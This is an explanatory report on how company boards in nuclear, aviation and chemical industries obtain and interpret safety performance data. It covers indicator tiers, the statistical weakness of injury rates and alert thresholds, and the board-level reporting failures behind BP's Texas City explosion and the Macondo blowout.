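# How boards obtain and use safety performance data in high-hazard industries

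## Why boards depend on managers for safety information

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, and answers to shareholders for how managers run the business. In companies that operate nuclear reactors, build or fly aircraft, or process dangerous chemicals, the board's responsibilities include preventing major accidents, which are rare events such as explosions, reactor accidents and air crashes that can kill many people at once. Most directors never work near these hazards. They learn about them from reports and presentations, nearly all prepared by the managers they oversee.

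According to Personnel Today's *HSE launches leadership guide for employers in hazardous industries*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, pointed to several inquiries into major accidents that found failures by managers at least as significant as technical faults and human error. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), written by regulators and company safety specialists from several countries, lists missing or inadequate information, including at board level, among the recurrent features of past accidents. It does not give a count of how many accidents had this feature.

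Each of the three industries has its own overseers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors, and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates how well companies run them. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft designs and supervises the airlines. Chemical and oil companies answer to HSE in Britain and to several agencies in the United States. Congress also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone.

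### Who sits on a board, and how often it meets

Executive directors also manage the company, and the chief executive is usually one of them. Non-executive directors, whom Americans call outside directors, have no management job at the company and often have careers or board seats elsewhere. They advise the executives, question them and, if necessary, replace them.

Most directors of large American companies are outsiders. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) examined filings from 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed US companies. The average board had 10.7 directors, and 86% of all directors met the stock exchanges' test of independence from the company. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only director who did not meet it, so a typical board has only one member who knows the business from running it.

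Boards hand detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back. The New York Stock Exchange requires three: an audit committee for the accounts, a compensation committee for executives' pay, and a nominating committee to look for new directors. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025) found that most US public companies have three or four committees and eight to 12 directors. A committee does not relieve the other directors of responsibility. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council writes the governance code for listed companies. Its advisory *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) states that a committee should report to the full board after every meeting and that the board remains responsible for the important decisions.

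S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in the year that Spencer Stuart examined, with a median of six. About a third met five times or fewer, and the range was two to 28. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* explains that extra meetings often follow an upheaval such as an investigation, a merger or the sudden departure of a chief executive. Six full-day meetings would give directors about 48 hours a year to cover all their business, including strategy, accounts, acquisitions, lawsuits, succession and safety. Committee work and reading at home add to those hours, but independent directors sit on an average of 2.1 public company boards, so many must divide their time between companies.

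Most directors do not come from plant operations. Among independent directors in the S&P 500, 31% are present or former chief executives and 28% have a background in finance. Among new directors, the shares are 37% and 27%, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). These categories do not show how many directors have run a hazardous plant, and a former chief executive of an oil company may know a great deal about one. But the CSB's guidance for the boards of offshore oil and gas companies sets a low bar, which suggests that expertise in major hazards is uncommon on boards. It recommends that at least one director have the education, experience and training to assess information about these hazards.

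### How the information gap opens

The gap between what managers know and what directors know builds up in stages, and none of them requires anyone to be dishonest.

Boards depend on managers for safety information partly because managers and their staff run the hazardous operations every day. An operator or a maintenance technician is usually the first to notice that something has gone wrong with a safeguard. Managers also choose what to measure. A chemical plant produces an enormous quantity of readings, work orders and inspection notes, and only a few become safety indicators, the numbers or ratings that a company tracks over time to judge how well it controls a hazard. If no indicator covers a particular weakness, that weakness will not appear in any later summary, however honest the summary is. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide that the regulator produced with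 the British chemical industry, says that many organisations lack good information on how well they manage major hazards because they count little except incidents and near misses.

Managers also prepare the board papers, the documents that directors read before a meeting. The FRC makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that management gives the board accurate, timely and clear information. This arrangement is hard to avoid because nobody else has the information, but it puts the chief executive in charge of the evidence the board uses to review their performance. Non-executive directors should ask for more when a paper seems incomplete, but they can only do so when they can tell that something is missing.

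Pay can also distort what managers report. Executives' bonuses often depend on production, cost and profit, and sometimes on safety scores, so an executive who reports a bad number can lose money. British inspectors of major chemical sites use the *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022) from the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authorities. One of its sample questions is how senior leaders keep incentive schemes from undermining the control of hazards. The OECD's experts put a similar question to directors. The risk is plausible and widely feared, but neither group gives figures on how often pay distorts reports.

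Finally, managers condense the information as it moves up the company. A supervisor summarises it for the plant manager, the plant manager for the division, the division for head office, and head office for the board. Each of them has to leave things out to make the result short enough for part-time directors to read. If the board sees only a company-wide average, it can miss that one plant is badly maintained.

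A chief executive can tell the board everything he knows and still leave it badly informed, because safety information passes through most of these stages before it reaches senior managers. HSE observed that when a major incident exposes failed safeguards, the failures often surprise senior managers who "sincerely believed" that the controls worked. Judith Hackitt, while chair of HSE, called senior managers and directors "far too detached from the reality" on the ground in a foreword to the Chemical Industries Association's *Process Safety Best Practice Guide*.

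Directors can get information beyond the board papers by visiting sites, talking to staff, meeting without the executives present and taking independent advice at the company's expense. The FRC encourages all of these. The COMAH Competent Authorities want leaders to look for areas of concern rather than wait for reports, but they are wary of the "VIP trip". They say a useful visit might include checking the backlog of overdue work, auditing a permit for a dangerous job, or finding out which safety devices operators have overridden. Directors need some technical knowledge to make these checks, or a companion who has it.

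### Four states between a fact and a decision

After an accident, people ask whether the board "knew", but that word can cover several different situations. The company may have had data about a failing safeguard that nobody sent to the board. Directors may have received the data without understanding them, or understood them without acting on them.

An invented company will show the difference. It owns several chemical plants, and at one of them the pressure relief valves have begun to stick. (A relief valve opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. If it sticks shut, the vessel may burst.)

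Suppose first that the technicians take 80 valves to the workshop during the year, clean them, test them, and record 80 passes. Twelve had stuck shut before the cleaning, but the form has no box for that. Directors could not learn about the stuck valves by asking for the data, because nobody recorded them.

Suppose instead that the technicians test each valve before they clean it. The plant's database now holds 12 failures out of 80, or 15%. The monthly return to head office gives only the percentage of tests completed on time, so the board reads "98% complete" and is satisfied, unaware of the failure rate in the company's own database.

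In another version of this example, the 15% figure does reach the board, but it appears on page 140 of the papers, under an engineer's abbreviation and next to a falling injury rate. The directors don't know whether 15% is ordinary or alarming, and are reluctant to ask.

A director who once ran a refinery may understand what the stuck valves mean and explain it to the others. The directors ask management for a plan, but the repair would mean shutting the plant in a profitable quarter. A takeover bid takes up the next meeting, and no one raises the valves again. The valves remain stuck even though the directors had the information and understood it.

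After an explosion at a plant, investigators need different evidence to establish whether the company had a safety figure and whether directors saw it, understood it and acted on it. The database can show that someone in the company had the figure, but investigators need the board papers to establish that any director saw it. The best evidence that directors understood it is usually the questions they asked. Budgets and the follow-up at later meetings show whether they acted. These differences also matter legally, since Delaware courts, which hear many cases against US directors, treat a board that never set up a reporting system differently from one that ignored its system's warnings.

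The remedies differ too. The OECD's experts list failures of competence, information, understanding and action as separate features of past accidents, and some of their questions for directors address only one of these failures. They ask whether indicators come with an explanation of their purpose and content. Such an explanation would help with page 140 but not with the missing box on the form. They also tell leaders to answer the questions themselves before discussing them with staff, and not to pass the list to the safety manager. For the last version of the story, the COMAH authorities suggest that leaders pick corrective actions at random and check that someone completed them. Sending the board more data, the most common response to a failure of oversight, would fix only the second version and might well make the third worse.

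### Why a clean record proves little

Directors are used to judging managers by results. This works fairly well for profit, because results arrive every quarter, but major accidents are so rare that directors can learn very little from their absence.

Suppose a plant has a dangerous pressure surge about once a year and three safeguards against it, each of which fails one time in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, all three will fail together in one surge out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the plant can expect a major accident about once in 1,000 years. If one safeguard stops working altogether and nobody notices, the expected rate rises tenfold, to about one accident in 100 years. The plant would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% when all three safeguards were in service (0.999¹⁰).

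A director who initially gave the two possibilities even odds should, after ten years without an accident, put the probability that the plant is sound at only 52%. Showing from a clean record alone, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is no worse than one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation. The example is also optimistic, since real safeguards often share a maintenance crew and a budget and are likely to decay together.

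According to HSE, most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and a major incident happens when defects in several of them coincide. Chance often determines whether a failure causes a small leak or a catastrophe. This is why the OECD's experts admire organisations with a "chronic sense of unease", where people do not take ten years without an incident as a sign that the next one is far off.

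Boards can easily confuse process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, with the prevention of everyday injuries. The two kinds of accident have different causes and remedies, so handrails and gloves do nothing for a corroded pipe or a stuck valve. Slips, falls and cut hands, unlike major accidents, are common. A company with 50 recorded injuries a year will notice within months if the rate doubles, and managers can show directors how the rate responds to their efforts. The paper *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* calls the distinction between the two subjects "relatively clear", but the injury rate may be the only safety number that directors see change. If it falls year after year, they may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the plant is getting safer in every respect. The CSB therefore tells boards to report process safety data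 to shareholders, "not solely personnel safety data".

### No audited accounts for safety

Directors have help overseeing a company's finances that they mostly lack when overseeing safety. Common accounting rules let them compare results across years and companies. An outside auditor examines the accounts and signs an opinion on them, and the audit committee can question the auditor without managers present. Financial oversight is still hard, and auditors have missed some very large frauds.

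In most hazardous industries, no outside professional signs a yearly opinion on whether the safeguards work as managers report. Government inspectors visit, but they check only a sample and report to their agency. Companies also carry out their own safety audits, but HSE complained that these can be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration, and that auditors may check that the right procedures exist without checking that they control the danger.

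Every S&P 500 board in Spencer Stuart's count has an audit committee, and finance specialists chair 59% of those committees. Only 15% of the boards have a committee for environment, health and safety, up from 8% in 2015. Most S&P 500 companies could never cause a major accident, so the shares in energy (43%) and utilities (45%) are a fairer measure, but even these are below half. A board without such a committee may assign safety to another committee or keep it for the full board, so the count understates the attention directors give to safety. Nobody has measured that attention well. The CSB cites a survey of executives in which process safety was among the topics that boards discuss least, but the survey came from DuPont Sustainable Solutions, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject.

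Nuclear power comes closest to being an exception. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced people from other companies into each American plant to judge how well its managers run it, and chief executives can see how their plants compare with the rest of the industry's.

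## What safety indicators measure and how much they can show

Boards in other industries rarely receive an outside rating like this, so they depend mostly on their company's own safety indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries, fires or chemical releases. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in place and working before harm occurs, such as the share of relief valves that open at the right pressure in tests. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry* (2008) makes much the same distinction between "outcome" and "activities" indicators.

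### When a failure is also a warning

Whether an event is a leading or a lagging indicator can depend on which failure one is trying to prevent. A fatal explosion is clearly lagging and an overdue inspection is clearly leading, but a small leak can be either. Suppose a corroded pipe leaks a few kilograms of flammable gas, which drifts away without catching fire. An engineer in charge of corrosion would count the leak as a result, because the pipe has already failed. An engineer in charge of preventing explosions would treat it as a warning, because if a bigger leak follows, only the gas detectors, the shut-off valves and the absence of a spark may prevent a disaster.

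Specialists disagree about how to handle such cases. In the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which American chemical engineers founded and more than 225 companies support, a near miss can be either a leading or a lagging indicator, and minor releases serve as leading indicators of major ones. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, which draws on its writers' work on HSE's 2006 guide, rejects this. It argues that companies should start from the outcome a safety system ought to deliver, then look for evidence that the system delivers it. Many can't say what that outcome is. For example, people who ran permit-to-work systems, which require written permission for dangerous jobs, had difficulty agreeing on what the permits were for.

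Directors need to know which safeguard failed and what protection remained behind it. Labelling an indicator "leading" on a chart doesn't tell them either, so they don't need to settle the argument about the term.

Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret because a rise may be good news. CCPS reports that when companies start a near-miss programme, the number of reports rises at first because staff become more alert and more willing to report. A board that sees reported near misses rise from 20 to 60 can't tell from the total whether the plant has become more dangerous or staff are reporting more of what happens. Automatic records, such as how often an emergency shutdown system has activated, are a useful check because they depend less on people's willingness to report.

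### The four tiers

Oil and chemical companies now use a scheme developed in response to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), investigators found that the industry typically tracked slips, trips and falls instead of indicators that could help prevent catastrophic failures. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, to help write a standard. The current edition, API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers, and CCPS publishes a matching guide.

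| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the more serious consequences | 600 kg of propane escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 60 kg of propane escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 3 | Near misses and other challenges to safety systems | A relief valve fails to open at its set pressure in a workshop test |
| 4 | How well people carry out and manage safety work | Technicians complete 98% of inspections of safety-critical equipment on time |

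Whether a release counts as Tier 1 or Tier 2 depends on the substance, how much escapes in any one hour, and whether it escapes indoors or outdoors. For a flammable gas outdoors, CCPS sets the Tier 1 threshold at 500 kg and the Tier 2 threshold at 50 kg. Indoors, 50 kg is enough for Tier 1. For the most poisonous gases, the outdoor threshold for Tier 1 is 5 kg.

A smaller release can also reach Tier 1 through consequences such as an injury that keeps a worker away for a day or more, an official evacuation of the neighbourhood, or a fire that costs the company at least $100,000. Luck therefore affects the count. In one of CCPS's worked examples, an operator slips while responding to a small spill and misses work, which makes the spill a Tier 1 event. If he slips several hours after the spill is over, his injury does not count as a process safety event.

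Severity points help to distinguish a bad fall from a catastrophe. Each Tier 1 event gets 1, 3, 9 or 27 points for each kind of consequence it has, up to a maximum of 135. Companies can also divide the number of events by hours worked to compare sites of different sizes. However, a large building project on a site adds thousands of hours, so the rate can drop even though the pipes leak as often as before.

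API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside individual facilities. CCPS explains that indicators in the lower tiers differ too much from plant to plant for fair comparison. As a result, boards can most easily compare their companies with competitors by counting releases that have already happened. A board that looked only at those counts could miss the 12 stuck valves at the invented chemical plant in the previous section, which would be Tier 3 events. The plant's reassuring "98% complete" figure was a Tier 4 indicator.

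The industry also largely set the thresholds itself. The committee that drafted the standard included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. API had invited a wide range of participants, but membership was voluntary. The CSB still accepted the standard in 2022 as an "acceptable alternative" to what it had asked for.

### Why injury rates say little about major accidents

Many boards know a different number much better. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, describe the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) as the main measure of safety for nearly 50 years, in use from the worksite to the boardroom. It counts injuries and illnesses at work that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal duties:

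TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a TRIR of 1.5 means roughly 1.5 recordable cases per 100 workers. A cut finger that needs four stitches counts the same as a death, and near misses are left out even when they could have killed someone.

A low TRIR is weak evidence about major accidents because the injuries it counts have largely different causes. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, gives the example of Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards poorly. He points out that nobody in the airline business would judge the safety of flights by how often staff get hurt. People may confuse the two kinds of safety because of the Heinrich triangle, which shows many minor accidents at the base and a few serious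 ones at the top. Hopkins cites the argument that many people misread it to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones.

Even as a measure of ordinary injuries, TRIR is limited because most of its changes are random. Ten construction companies gave Hallowell and colleagues monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years (17, according to the paper's opening summary). The researchers fitted a statistical model to each company's history and tested how well it predicted later rates. They concluded that changes in TRIR were 96% to 98% random, and that predictions became reasonable only with at least 100 months of data. They also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths.

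The paper gives the total exposure as 3.26 trillion worker-hours, which can't be right. Ten companies would together have needed about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years. If the figure should be in billions, the workforce would be about 109,000, which is believable. Any such error does not affect the part of the argument that rests on probability alone.

A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours reports 1.4, and one with 24 injuries in 6 million hours reports 0.8. The difference between those two rates could be chance, because their intervals (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19) overlap so much. Reporting a TRIR of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place would take about 300 million hours,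 or a year's work by 150,000 people. Hallowell and colleagues therefore warn that companies that judge performance by TRIR are probably rewarding random variation.

The finding about deaths deserves more caution, because deaths are much rarer than injuries and a real association could be hard to detect. The paper does not state how many deaths its data contained. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article from a British safety magazine, cites contrary evidence from mining research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, in which a very large dataset gave strong evidence that lagging indicators can predict later deaths. Both results could be true if the relationship appears only across many mines or companies and not in one company's yearly figures. A board can learn little about explosions from either result, since most deaths at work happen one at a time.

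### How many releases should worry a board?

Counting releases instead of injuries gives directors a measure of the right hazard, but the count still varies by chance. Suppose a plant averages four releases a year and managers must alert the board in any year with eight or more, twice the average. Chance alone could trigger an alert.

The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly k releases in a year when the long-run average is λ:

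P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. When λ is 4, the probabilities of zero to seven releases add up to 0.949. The probability of eight or more is therefore 0.051, so the board will receive a false alarm in about 5% of years even though nothing at the plant has changed.

Now suppose that corrosion doubles the true rate to eight releases a year. With λ at 8, the probability of seven or fewer releases is 0.453, so in about 45% of years the plant would stay below the threshold and the board would hear nothing. If the higher rate lasted, the chance of the board hearing nothing two years running would be about 21% (0.453²).

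Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Alert the board at | False alarm when the rate is still 4 | No alert when the rate has doubled to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21% of years | 19% of years |
| 7 or more | 11% | 31% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 45% |
| 10 or more | 1% | 72% |

A board that is more concerned about a major accident than about an unnecessary meeting might reasonably choose six. It would then get a false alarm in about one year in five at a plant where nothing has changed.

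These percentages assume that releases happen independently and one at a time, at a constant rate through the year. They also assume that the plant runs for about the same number of hours each year and that staff record every release under the same definition. The calculation treats the old average of four as known exactly, but a real company would have to estimate it from a few years of noisy data.

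These assumptions do not hold at real plants. If one cold night cracks several pipes, releases come in clusters, the yearly count varies more than the model predicts, and the false alarm rate rises above 5%. If staff stop reporting small leaks, the board may miss a doubling far more often than 45% of the time.

More data help only if they concern the same problem. A company with ten such plants might expect 40 releases a year in total and set its alert at 51, which again gives false alarms in about 5% of years. The company would almost always detect a doubling of the rate at every plant. But if the rate doubled at only one plant, the expected total would rise from 40 to 44, and the actual total would stay below the alert level in about 84% of years. The board would do better to look at each plant as well as the total.

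### What a run of zeros can prove

Directors often see a zero on a safety report, such as no failures in this year's valve tests. The rule of three estimates how high the failure rate could still be. If each test has the same probability p of failure and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without any failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

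Eighty tests without a failure therefore leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 3.75%. If the engineers who designed the plant assumed that no more than 1% of valves would stick, the company would need about 300 clean tests in a row to support them. (The same rule lies behind the 3,000 accident-free years in the previous section.)

The rule also applies to injury rates. A contractor with 50 full-time workers and no recordable injuries in a year has a TRIR of zero, but under the rule its true rate could be as high as 6. The table in Hallowell and colleagues gives 7.68 for the same case because their method, which also sets a lower limit, gives a slightly higher upper limit. With either figure, a small company could have a year without recordable injuries and still be a rather dangerous workplace.

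The rule fails if the tests can't reveal the problem, as when technicians clean the valves before testing them. It also overstates the evidence from tests that are not independent. Testing eighty valves from one batch, all in clean service, provides little evidence about an older batch handling sticky material.

### What leading indicators add, and how they fail

Leading indicators can provide data when accidents are too rare to do so. The invented chemical plant may never have had an explosion, but its valve tests can give 80 results a year. If 12 of those are failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 9% to 24%. If the design assumed 1%, even this wide range is enough to show that something is wrong, and the company can repair the valves before a failure contributes to an accident.

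It is less clear which leading indicators belong in board papers. In CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, 41 of 43 companies used them, but the number per company ranged from three to 28. The survey concluded that the industry was still "experimenting and discovering" which ones worked. In the companies' own opinion, what worked best was tracking overdue safety actions, learning from near misses, and showing senior leaders the most relevant measures.

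CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a training workshop, teaches companies to check the "leading value" of their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators. The obvious way is to see whether an indicator worsens before releases increase. But a plant with four releases a year will struggle to do this, for the reasons just given, and may need to pool its data with similar plants. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading metrics don't predict the future any more than lagging ones do. They are still useful because they show weaknesses that managers can fix.

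Many leading indicators measure activity when the board needs to know about condition. One activity measure in CCPS's 2022 guide is the percentage of due inspections of safety-critical equipment that staff completed on time. One condition measure is the percentage of a plant's running time during which safety-critical equipment was in a failed state. If a plant runs for 8,000 hours in a year and its main gas detector is known to be broken for 400 of them, the condition measure is 5%. The inspection measure could still be 100%, because an inspector may have found the fault during an inspection done on schedule.

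Boards need data on both the condition of equipment and the completion of checks. The failed-state measure includes only faults that an inspection or a breakdown has revealed, so a plant can improve its score by inspecting less. In testimony for API, Keim listed both the completion of checks on safety-critical equipment and the results of those checks as examples of Tier 4 indicators. A single line in the board papers, such as "80 valves tested, 12 failed", can report both.

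Targets create a further problem because people can often meet them without improving what the indicator is meant to measure. Several of CCPS's suggested indicators would be easy to game. A manager can cut the percentage of overdue safety actions by moving their due dates, or raise the share of staff who pass a safety course at the first attempt by setting an easier exam. A maintenance team with a target for completed inspections has a reason to do the quick ones first and postpone the difficult ones.

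Lagging indicators can be gamed too, since the easiest way to reduce reported injuries is to report fewer of them. SHP names under-reporting and the misclassification of severity as the main biases in injury rates. In the CCPS survey, a few companies said that a lingering link between reporting and discipline may have discouraged reports at some of their sites. These sources don't show how common gaming is, but CCPS lists independence from "pressure to achieve a specific outcome" among the qualities of a good indicator. That independence is hard to maintain once a manager's bonus depends on the indicator, unless someone outside the manager's control collects the data.

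## How chemical and oil companies' boards came to monitor process safety

In 2003 and 2004, the bonus scheme at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, included only one safety measure, the rate of recordable injuries. The refinery reported its lowest rate ever in July 2004. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

Two bodies then examined how BP managed safety. Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The CSB also urged BP to convene an independent panel, which BP did, with former US Secretary of State James Baker as chair. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries but did not look for the root causes of the explosion.

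Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and other information about process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). The CSB's evidence shows fairly clearly which of these two failures applied to the executives, but leaves more doubt about the directors.

### A tower with a nine-foot gauge

BP acquired the refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco at the start of 1999. On the morning of the accident, workers were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At one point the liquid stood 158 feet deep while the control room's screen showed 7.9 feet.

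When the tower overflowed, its relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with an open stack, a 1950s design. A flare would have burned the vapour off safely, but neither Amoco nor BP had installed one. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the nearest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum.

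According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. BP and Amoco had investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three of the eight were not in any of BP's databases.

### What went up to the board

BP's safety policy required the head of each business unit to report on safety to the group chief executive every year. In practice, refinery heads sent their reports to the staff of the group vice-president for refining, and the staff merged them. Managers in the refining and marketing division then compiled another report for the chief executive. The vice-president's staff also combined the reports of BP's divisions into a single document for the board's ethics and environment committee.

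Three major accidents at Texas City killed three workers in 2004. Neither the division's report to the chief executive for that year nor the reports to the board mentioned the accidents, and the division's report described "real advancements" in safety performance. BP's policy explicitly required the division to report deaths, so a missing indicator cannot explain the omissions.

The policy also covered injuries, illnesses, days away from work, oil spills of more than a barrel, and some chemical releases. BP classified spills as environmental incidents and set the thresholds with pollution in mind. The policy did not require any indicator designed for process safety.

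A small process safety group at the refinery tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests, and how promptly managers completed safety actions. But these figures were not part of the refinery's performance contract, the managers' own contracts or the bonus scheme, which gave costs a weight of 50% and the injury rate 10%.

Completing safety actions counted towards bonuses until 2003, when managers removed it from the formula. The share completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change. He may have been right, but if the bonus had encouraged people to mark unfinished actions as complete, the earlier 95% may have been too high.

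BP also counted losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, citing the Baker Panel, describes this measure as "tracked but not managed". The yearly total rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Under the Poisson model described in the previous section, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about 32 (√(399 + 607)) if the true rate had not changed. The actual rise of 208 was more than six times that. Better reporting could account for some of the increase, but chance could not plausibly account for it all.

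### Where the warnings stopped

Plenty of people had warned BP's managers in words as well as numbers. The CSB's investigators identified who received many of these warnings.

| Date | Warning | Most senior known recipients |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study raised "serious concerns" about a major accident after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years | Executives in London |
| March 2004 | BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits and found that business units did not understand or address major hazards | The chief executive of refining and marketing |
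| September 2004 | A process safety presentation classed Texas City as high risk | BP's refining leadership |
| October 2004 | The refinery's head described the year's fatal accidents and showed pictures of the dead | The chief executive of refining and marketing and the senior executive team |
| February 2005 | Refinery managers presented a culture survey that found budget cuts, poor training and pressure to put production before safety | The group vice-president for refining |
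| March 2005 | The refinery's business plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Refinery management |

BP's senior executives therefore received the information and understood at least part of it, since the vice-president for refining asked in 2002 how the Texas City refinery had "gotten into such a poor state". Later that year he told refinery heads that refining was in financial "crisis mode". In late 2004, BP's refining leaders asked Texas City to cut its budget by 25%. The refinery's head argued that this was too much and got less than half of the cut reversed.

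The executives acted on safety, but mostly on personal safety rather than process safety. After the auditors' report of March 2004, the head of refining and marketing ordered reviews of vehicle safety and of how workers followed rules. The refinery added training and discipline. According to BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining, the leadership considered stepping in further at Texas City, but decided not to because the injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

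What the board knew is less clear. The chief executive of refining and marketing was an executive director, so at least one board member had seen several of the warnings. But the investigators traced none of them to the non-executive directors, and the committee's written reports left out the accidents that might have prompted questions. Merritt's "either" summarizes this evidence fairly. In such a case, a company could truthfully say that its board was informed about safety every year and that a board member knew of the danger, even though the directors whose job was to challenge management had received neither the figures nor the warnings.

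Directors could have learned from public sources what to ask. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in 2000, and HSE advised in its 2003 report on them that corporate directors should monitor major accident risks. In 2004, three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. They recommended separate indicators for major hazards and warned that days away from work were a poor guide to process safety.

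### A director, a set of indicators and an outsider

The two investigations judged BP's board by different standards. The Baker Panel concluded that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that managers ran an effective process safety system at the five refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the board "did not provide effective oversight" of BP's safety culture and its programmes for preventing major accidents. Neither body decided whether any director had broken the law.

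The panel also found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries, not only Texas City. It concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety, according to a statement quoted in Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

BP already had a board committee that monitored safety. What it lacked, according to the CSB's investigators, was any director with specific responsibility for health and safety, or with a background in refining or process safety. The agency addressed three recommendations to the board:

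- Appoint an additional non-executive director with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety, and put that person on the committee.
- Make sure that senior executives set up an incident reporting programme in which staff can report without fear, managers act promptly, and someone tracks each corrective action until it is finished.
- Make sure that senior executives use both leading and lagging process safety indicators in the refineries.

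The Baker Panel made ten recommendations of its own. It too wanted better indicators, and it asked BP's board to monitor how the company carried out the recommendations. An independent monitor would help by reporting to the board every year for five years, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions BP's US Refineries*.

An expert director can recognise that 607 losses of containment is a bad number, but only if it appears in the board papers. A monitor can visit a refinery and report numbers that managers left out, though directors without technical knowledge may not know how worried to be about them. The board would have needed both at Texas City, because its reports contained too little and no director had the background to notice what was missing.

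BP said that it would adopt the panel's recommendations and, in a statement carried by Reliable Plant, that it had already taken a number of actions in line with them. It appointed L. Duane Wilson, who had served on the panel, as the independent expert who would monitor its progress. Courts and regulators can impose monitors on a company, whereas Wilson served with BP's agreement. He knew the refineries well, but he had helped to write the recommendations he was checking progress against. He was therefore better placed to notice that BP had failed to carry out a recommendation than that the recommendation was too narrow.

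### Was Macondo a test of the remedy?

In April 2010, before Wilson's five years were up, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which the contractor Transocean was operating for BP, killed 11 people and caused a devastating oil spill.

The Baker Panel had studied refineries, and the CSB's recommendations to the board on reporting and indicators applied to BP's "refinery organization". Macondo belonged to a different division, exploration and production. BP's directors could have carried out every recommendation and still received no useful indicator of whether the company was controlling its wells, so the Macondo accident does not show that the reforms had failed.

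Macondo is a better test of whether the two companies had absorbed the reasoning behind the recommendations, and it suggests they had not. Five years after Texas City, a good injury record could still coexist with a failure to control the major hazard. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The following year, in the document that explained its executives' pay, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own measures, despite the deaths. Injuries still weighed heavily in those measures.

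BP changed more after the Macondo blowout than it had before. Bob Dudley, who became chief executive after the blowout, later likened it to a near-death experience. The company restructured its exploration and production business and, as the OECD notes, put safety and operational risk under a member of its most senior executive team. In November 2010 it appointed Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had sat on the Baker Panel, as a non-executive director.

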